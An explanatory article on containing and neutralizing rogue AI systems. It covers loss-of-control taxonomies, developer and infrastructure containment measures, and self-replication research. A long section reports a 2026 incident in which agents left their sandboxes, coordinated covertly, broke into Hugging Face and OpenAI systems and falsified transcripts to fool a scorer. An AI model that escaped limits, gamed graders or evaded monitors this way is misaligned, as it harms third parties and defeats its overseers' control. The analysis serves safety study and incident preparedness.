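# Containing and Neutralizing a Rogue AI When Control Can Still Be Regained at High Cost

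## What a costly but recoverable loss of control is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of tasks. They include the language models behind chatbots and the agents that use those models to write code, run programs and act online with little supervision. When people can still regain control, the response has two main steps. Containment stops an ongoing incident by taking away what the system needs to run, spread or act, such as data centers, network connections or electricity. Neutralization removes the threat so that operators can safely restore what they switched off.

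The definition excludes everyday failures of AI products, such as a chatbot threatening a user. Loss of control would require a system that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and is deployed with enough access to do harm. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That was five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

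### Extremely costly or impossible

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report described loss of control as AI systems being outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the phrase does not settle whether an incident counts if regaining control is possible but very difficult and expensive. The Safety Report's 2026 definition explicitly includes such incidents.

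In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher's taxonomy first divides incidents by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible", because a response plan is useful only if control can be regained. If it can't, then by definition no containment measure will succeed, so any useful work has to happen before the incident. Gruetzemacher calls this work resilience. His examples include autonomous robots that stop working unless infrastructure under human control periodically renews a cryptographic permission, and power systems with a physical shutdown that no cyberattack alone can bypass. Such safeguards could move a scenario from the impossible category to the costly one.

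The boundary therefore depends partly on preparation, and responders in the middle of an incident may not know whether they can still regain control. If they guess wrong, they might give up on an incident they could have ended, or shut down a power grid when it is already too late to help. Gruetzemacher wants researchers to identify the impossible scenarios in advance, but he gives responders no test to apply during an incident.

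### Apollo Research's three grades

Stix and colleagues arrived at a similar division by surveying the literature. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both stopping the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already started. Both parts matter in an engineered pandemic, because switching off the system that designed the pathogen would not stop the infection.

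Deviation, the mildest grade, covers events that cause some harm but are easy and cheap to stop. Stix and colleagues mention two that have already happened: a coding system wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought goods when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people take machines offline while the system resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction.

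To draw the boundaries, the team converted each estimate of damage into a score on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The bounded grade begins at $1.4 billion, a score of about 62. Stix and colleagues based this threshold on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. The grade's upper limit is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no numerical threshold for this in the literature. Eight of the twelve scenarios were graded bounded, and the other four, all about human extinction, were graded strict. None were graded deviation, and the least costly scenario came to $30 billion.

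These numbers are less precise than they look because Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore cannot distinguish a disaster that responders could stop within hours from an equally costly one that would run for months, and anyone planning containment would want to know the difference. The team acknowledges that economic impact may be an imperfect proxy, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarizes the work, presents the taxonomy as approximate.

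The bounded grade roughly matches the Safety Report's "extremely costly" category, but Stix and colleagues sort mainly by total damage, whereas the Safety Report sorts by how costly it is to regain control. Their strict grade centres on extinction, while Gruetzemacher's "impossible" category also includes futures in which people survive but remain permanently marginal.

Other organisations use the term more broadly still. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, applies it wherever human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It sets no condition about the cost of recovery. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of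 control as a system departing so far from its authorized constraints that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. That could describe one company's trouble with one product. A US Senate bill of September 2025, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists behaviour contrary to human instructions among its criteria, and on a literal reading the deleted database would qualify.

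Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A definition that covers both a deleted database and a global catastrophe is too broad to provide one.

### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly band into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against the people trying to regain control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control through speed, tight coupling or dependence without any system intending it. For example, many agents might interact faster than people can supervise them, or their escalating competition for energy or financial liquidity might exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. More slowly, a society might rely on AI for so long that it loses the skills to do without it.

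That last case stretches the definition Gruetzemacher borrows, because the Safety Report's chapter covers active loss of control and sets passive over-reliance aside in a footnote. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports the wider reading, arguing that people can lose control through AI-caused disruption even if no AI system gains it.

Adversarial and accidental incidents call for different responses because an adversary adapts to each measure, while accidental dynamics stop once people break the connections that sustain them. Gruetzemacher assigns deliberate, escalating measures to adversarial incidents and automatic circuit-breakers to accidental ones, and he accepts that some incidents will be a mix of both. He sorts containment measures into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt.

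| Class | Scope of containment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring; isolating one system |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutting down cloud regions; cutting network links; disabling autonomous robots |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and industrial production |

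Gruetzemacher calls the lines between the classes grey and intends them to mark rough orders of magnitude. He expects a large jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that spreads beyond one data center probably involves many agents or many copies of a system, so shutting down two or three more is unlikely to be enough.

Class 0 fits awkwardly with the Safety Report's definition, which concerns the cost of regaining control. Gruetzemacher holds that incidents of every class can be extremely costly, yet his description of Class 0 includes events that a developer could trivially stop without outside help. In his example, an agent writes and spreads malware that exploits previously unknown software flaws before the developer shuts the agent down. The damage could be very large even though the developer regains control easily.

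The response to an incident has five stages: detection, incident confirmation, containment, neutralization and recovery. Incident confirmation means establishing that a suspected loss of control is real. Recovery repairs or restores what the incident and the containment measures damaged or switched off. Gruetzemacher uses "verification" for both incident confirmation and the later check that the threat is gone before anyone lifts containment. The two tasks rely on different evidence, and "clearance check" is a better name for the later one.

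His framework doesn't cover detection or incident confirmation, which he lists among its most obvious limitations. He maintains that the response should still work when both work poorly. That is plausible for local measures that cause little disruption, but harder to accept for Class 2, where he asks for extremely high confidence that the threat is real before anyone shuts down infrastructure that billions of people depend on.

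### The cybersecurity model

The order of the steps comes from ordinary computer security. In August 2012, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, by Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, as Revision 2 of its Special Publication 800-61. The guide describes a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. It groups eradication, which corresponds to neutralization, with containment and recovery in a single phase, whereas Gruetzemacher makes each a separate step.

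NIST replaced that guide in April 2025, a year before Gruetzemacher's paper cited it. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the old cycle suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow and organisations usually recovered within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The new version therefore spreads incident response across six continuing functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It also omits detailed instructions for handling an incident, because techniques change too often for a single static document.

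Nelson and colleagues still list containment, eradication and recovery in that order, which is the part Gruetzemacher borrowed. Their account of longer recoveries fits his framework less well. A company can tolerate disconnecting its network for an afternoon, but keeping it disconnected for a month could itself be a disaster.

### Why containment and neutralization are separate steps

Stopping an AI system is different from getting rid of it, and explaining why requires a few terms. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, stored in files that anyone with access can copy. A running instance is one copy of those weights loaded onto computers and in use. A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to an account or machine. Outbound network access is a program's ability to send data to other computers.

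Shutting down a data center stops every instance running there, but it leaves the weights on the disks and doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Blocking outbound network access keeps a system from reaching other machines, but stolen credentials will work again when the connection returns unless someone has revoked them. It is uncertain how far current systems could exploit these gaps. The Safety Report found in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, though, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

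Gruetzemacher's argument for two steps follows from this. Containment limits the damage, but the system may survive, dormant or confined. If operators then restore the networks and power with the system still in place, the danger returns at nearly its original size, and society will have endured the shutdown only to delay it. Containing the system a second time could be even harder, because an adversarial system may have learned from its failed attempt.

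Containment can be crude, but it has to come first because finding every copy of the AI takes time, and the harm would continue during the search. Neutralization is slower and more exact. Until it is finished, the containment measures stay in force and the losses they cause grow every day, which gives operators a strong reason to lift them too early.

In Gruetzemacher's account, recovery can begin while a system is contained but not yet removed. For instance, power might return while networks stay disconnected. He expects such a recovery to be harder and more painful than one that follows complete neutralization. Neutralization may be quick after an accidental incident, because it may require only disabling the mechanism the agents used to coordinate. It may take longer with an adversarial system, which may hide copies of itself or deceive the people trying to remove it.

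## Containment by the developer: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI ran the models on its own infrastructure, so it could stop them itself. On July 5, its staff cleaned up a service that agents had taken over. They restarted the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. The company shut down the models themselves only after another alert on July 19. Most of the detail comes from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. Outside investigators studied how the agents behaved, but not how OpenAI responded.

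### What a developer can switch off

A developer that still hosts a runaway system has five main containment measures, and OpenAI used all of them in July. The quickest is to stop the jobs in which the model is running, such as training runs or batches of tests, which ends every agent in them. Any files, accounts and programs that the agents have left on other machines remain. Someone could also launch another batch, so OpenAI both stopped the active test runs and blocked the test from starting again.

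Cutting outbound network access keeps agents from reaching new targets or sending data out. But agents that are still running can keep acting inside the developer's network, and programs they have already placed elsewhere keep working. The cut also has to cover shared services with internet access. Before the incident, OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that did. On July 20, responders at first denied the research environments all outbound access. They also blocked the shared service and later removed it from those environments.

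Revoking credentials closes the accounts responders know about, but it isn't enough if the intruder holds a signing key, the secret a service uses to issue credentials it will later accept. With the key, the intruder can make a new credential for each one responders cancel, until the operators replace the key.

Preserving evidence doesn't cut off an intruder's access, and it can get in the way of the other measures. Wiping a machine removes the intruder's foothold, which is anything left in the system that lets the intruder return, such as an account or a stolen key. But wiping also destroys the record, and without it responders don't know what else to look for. On July 5, OpenAI saved the compromised service's storage before rebuilding the service.

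The remaining measure is to lock the weights so that nobody can start new instances. OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training, into restricted storage. It removed the copies it found in their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Someone with the key could still run a locked model again, so the lock contains the model but does not yet neutralize it. The lock also doesn't affect other models that developers have built from the same weights, which OpenAI had to find and stop separately.

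### Warnings in May and June

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages.

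Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

The discussions began on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and replied, and agents began using the service as a message board. By May 26 agents were reaching the internet through the service, and a team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity around the same time. On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the service.

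A security alert followed on June 27. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and saw that they were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Stopping one test run is one of the least disruptive ways to contain an AI, and falls well within the local measures of Gruetzemacher's Class 0. The run continued, and late on July 4 the volume of agent activity knocked the service out.

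### The July 5 cleanup

The outage led to another alert on July 5. This time responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had administrator-level control of the service. They took the service offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They also withdrew a credential that many jobs shared, fixed the flaw they had identified and restricted the requests that agents could make. According to OpenAI, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8 an agent reached a public website.

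The cleanup was reasonable by ordinary security standards. Responders isolated the affected service, removed the intruder's access and fixed the vulnerability, which covers containment and what the NIST guides call eradication. Those steps are meant for intruders from outside, but here the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI restored their access on July 7.

The cleanup had not changed the research model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet existed, and later found that serious unauthorized communication had become more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the model. The test still included the unsolved tasks, so agents had the same reason to look for another way to score. The shared service also had further flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents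 had made a new one by the afternoon of July 8.

Neutralization would have required OpenAI to withdraw the model, or at least to change it and the test before restarting. Nobody attempted this because the people in charge didn't think they were dealing with a runaway AI. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Yet one team had seen signs of it in May, and responders had seen the board on June 27. In terms of Gruetzemacher's five stages, OpenAI confirmed that someone had compromised a server but missed the loss of control over the agents. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

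The company also claims that its current monitoring system, in which AI models read other models' written reasoning, would have caught the activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI tuned its monitors for the retrospective analysis to recognize the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and a future incident may look different.

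### What Hugging Face could stop

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents used leaked credentials and software flaws to run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private source code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines).

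*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the reconstruction, noted that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

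Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a response much like OpenAI's on July 5. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, removed the footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had run over a weekend, so this change may mean that the weekend slowed the response.

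Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events and find out what the attacker had touched. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own computers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities.

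It is less clear what ended the attack. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. But outside investigators later examined the agents' records and found that a large share of the agents stopped early on July 12, when their runs ended. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face's cleanup would have mattered either way, since other agents could have used the same footholds. But the end of the attack does not prove that a victim's defences can contain agents like these.

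Hugging Face also couldn't reach the source of the attack. When it published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it. By then, agents were working their way into OpenAI's internal network, and they continued until July 19.

### Shutting down the models

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's published chronology, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the system that stored them, gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox, and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool, which a system working against its investigators could have tried to exploit. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown started, agents solved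 one of their assigned tasks in the intended way.

Some delay was unavoidable, because the alert showed only odd account activity and responders had to connect it to a test. But the damage grew considerably while they investigated, and they eventually took a measure that OpenAI had turned down on June 27.

In the first hours of July 20, responders terminated six pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) that the models had created. They disabled 311 repositories in the package service that agents had been using for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had set up. They reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised and started rebuilding the whole cluster.

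The same day, OpenAI found credentials belonging to Hugging Face in files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It contacted Hugging Face so that the company could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out this exchange because it was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier. OpenAI had written to Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

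The models took longer to deal with than the machines. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference (using a trained model to produce output) connected to the model and to models derived from it. This suggests that the earlier shutdown hadn't covered everything. On July 29 the company shut down another checkpoint from the family that staff had overlooked, which was handling only a little traffic.

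OpenAI had trained these models and controlled the systems they ran on, yet it took nine days from July 20 to account for every version, assuming it has now done so. Finding copies on computers it did not control would be far harder.

Removing the research model alone would not have been enough. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found a copied signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the shared service. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported the discovery. The agents' model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major release, and OpenAI does not list it among the models that attacked Hugging Face. On July 5, the company had removed footholds but left the research model in use. The signing key was a foothold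 that outlasted the agents that had left it, and it let a model that hadn't been involved gain access.

### How the agents behaved

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

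Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both initially said the aim was to steal the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. From reading the paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Their motive matters to a responder trying to predict what a system will do next, because agents that only wanted the answers would have had no reason to attack.

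The agents divided the work, and some took on tasks that helped the group at the risk of failing their own. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Shutting down that agent alone would probably have changed little, because most assignments came from elsewhere.

Not all of the agents supported the attack. OpenAI quotes agents whose written reasoning called the activity clearly unethical and who left the board, and others who argued against particular tactics. Some took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data. Still, many agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. One held back over doubts about permission, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack,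 but some of them may have been busy with other projects or have stopped running, so they can't all be counted as refusing.

The most troubling finding for containment is that agents researched ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that there was little sign of agents trying to mislead human reviewers. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the investigators and the monitors were using different records. The falsification was minor and aimed at an automated scorer, but an equally skilled agent with a reason to hide from people would make the evidence that responders preserve much less reliable.

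Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable to read them. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their remit did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's repairs, so OpenAI is the only source for the claim that it removed the threat.

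### The pauses that followed

OpenAI's containment measures disrupted its research almost immediately. In its July statement, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while engineers fixed the flaws. Two longer pauses followed, one in August and one in September.

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 25 | All training and inference for the research model and its derivatives | OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model |
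| Announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26 |
| September 20 | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on October 1, with no live internet access |

OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with practice attacks and extend its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest runs stayed on hold.

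OpenAI's August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributes the new safeguards to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down for Astra even if no agent had left its sandbox.

In September another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the problem to September 20. By OpenAI's account, the breach was much smaller than the one in July, but the company halted work on all of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. In July OpenAI had let agents run for five and a half hours after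 an alert and then taken days to shut down one family of models.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had spent part of August hardening those environments, so the results reflect poorly on that work. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened the network restrictions and notified the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the exercise also had some benefit outside OpenAI.

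OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the arrangement that replaced the pause. Models now train offline with stored copies of web pages, behind several layers of isolation. The cut in outbound access, which began as an emergency measure, is now a standing condition of training, and models cannot practise on the live internet while it remains in place.

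OpenAI's assurance about the result is limited. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company said that its tests had found no way for agents to get online that was both trivially easy and hidden from its monitors. Agents might still have a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The assurance also depends on the monitors working. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

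Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and the events of September support their view. By October, a wider review of its models' activity had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity connected to its agents.

### Whether it was a loss of control

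The July incident comes close to meeting the first part of the Safety Report's definition, that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. After regaining internet access on July 8, agents acted for more than eleven days in ways nobody at OpenAI had authorized, and for most of that time nobody there knew what the agents were doing. They organized themselves, broke into another company and then attacked OpenAI's own network. If control requires knowing what a system is doing, OpenAI had lost control.

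The opposing view is that OpenAI still had control but failed to use it. The models ran on its infrastructure, so it could have stopped the agents at any time, and responders were able to end the test runs once they decided to.

The definition also requires that regaining control be extremely costly, and whether it was depends on which costs are counted. Ending the test runs took little effort. The cleanup took more, since it involved rebuilding a cluster, replacing credentials and withdrawing a family of models. The pause in training was more costly still, and OpenAI describes its response as "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research". But the agents were no longer running by August, so the costs OpenAI bore then to prevent another incident and prepare for Astra were not costs of regaining control in July.

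Nobody has published a figure for the total. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. This was not an estimate of the damage, but even if it were, it would be less than a tenth of the $1.4 billion at which Apollo Research's bounded grade begins.

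The incident therefore probably does not meet the strict definition. It fits more easily under RAND's broader one, which does not depend on the cost of recovery, though even then it is debatable whether this attack could have led to catastrophe. OpenAI's wording is consistent with using the strict definition. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, and describes "real loss of control" as something more capable models could allow.

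## Cutting off data centers, networks and power

OpenAI could end the July incident because its agents ran on its own computers. If a system has copied itself to other people's machines, its developer can't stop it alone, and somebody has to cut off what the copies need to run. Gruetzemacher calls these needs survival dependencies and lists five, ordered roughly from least to most collateral damage if shut down: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He thinks an AI system would need all five to function globally, but could survive in one place or region with only some of them.

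Gruetzemacher doesn't estimate how quickly anyone could shut any of these down. He warns that responders may not be able to tell where the system is running and might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

### Data centers

Large models run on accelerators, specialized chips that sit mostly in data centers. Shutting down a data center stops every instance of the model running there. The building's operator or the cloud company that rents out the machines can do this, and the cloud company could also stop one customer's jobs or shut down a single region. Stopping the machines may take only minutes, but finding out which ones to stop takes longer. In July OpenAI took days to track down every version of its model on its own computers. A cloud company would have to search thousands of customer accounts for a rogue AI that pays its bills like other customers or uses stolen capacity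 inside a real customer's account.

Whether copies could carry on elsewhere depends largely on the size of the model. Its weights consist of parameters, the individual numbers that training sets. To run at a useful speed, the model needs all of them in the memory of the chips it runs on, so the minimum is:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can store each parameter in one byte, or in half a byte with some loss of quality. At one byte each, a model of one trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB of memory. That takes eight accelerators with 141 GB each, since seven hold only 987 GB. Eight hold 1,128 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) worked with a model of 122 billion parameters whose files came to about 119 GB, close to the 122 GB expected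 at one byte per parameter.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | Eight accelerators of 141 GB |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | Four accelerators of 141 GB |
| 122 billion | About 1 | About 119 GB | Two accelerators of 80 GB |
| 27 billion | 1 | 27 GB | One high-end consumer graphics card of 32 GB |
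| 8 billion | 0.5 | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |

Denying a system computing power works best against the largest models, but a single overlooked server with eight accelerators could keep even a trillion-parameter model running. The system could no longer run thousands of copies of itself at full speed, though, and each additional copy would need another expensive machine that somebody might notice.

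A small model could run on home computers, which no authority can switch off one by one. Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that a current top-end consumer graphics card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Such models are less capable than the largest ones, but they are improving quickly. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that a large model could also spread its weights and computation across many consumer devices, but concedes that the delays might be excessive.

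### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Shutting down known data centers is much less useful if copies of the AI already exist elsewhere. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them.

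The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the component skills separately, including passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 tests in the institute's RepliBench collection. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

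Those tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. Outside the laboratory, a system would have to complete every step in sequence undetected, and AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the findings as results of controlled tests, not an assessment of real-world risk.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested newer models on the whole sequence at once, including the break-in. An agent had to hack into a second machine, copy a model's files onto it and get the copy to respond to requests. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

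None of these commercial models had access to its own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen, an open-weight model, instead. A real rogue AI could do the same, and responders might then search for copies of the model that escaped while a different one was spreading.

The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, and the 27-billion-parameter version in 33%. The smaller model's rate matches GPT-5.4's, but its task was easier because it had far less data to move. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

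The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored its login details where a real application rarely would. The team also told the agent which machine to attack and supplied one with suitable chips. Air and colleagues did not test whether the agent could find vulnerable machines with such chips on the open internet, which they expect would be the main obstacle. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an expert who compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

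That criticism is somewhat weaker now than it was in May. In July, OpenAI's agents got past a real company's defences. Later that month, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests also tried to break into real organisations, but they failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts. Both cases concern hacking, though, which is only the first half of replication.

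Even a system that can replicate may not try to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a similar test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services to reclaim resources.

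If the threat of shutdown prompts the AI to copy itself, responders would do better to cut off every known location at once than to close data centers one by one. This is in tension with Gruetzemacher's advice to escalate step by step against an adversarial system, because early steps that are too weak to contain the system could give it both a reason to spread and the time to do it.

### Networks

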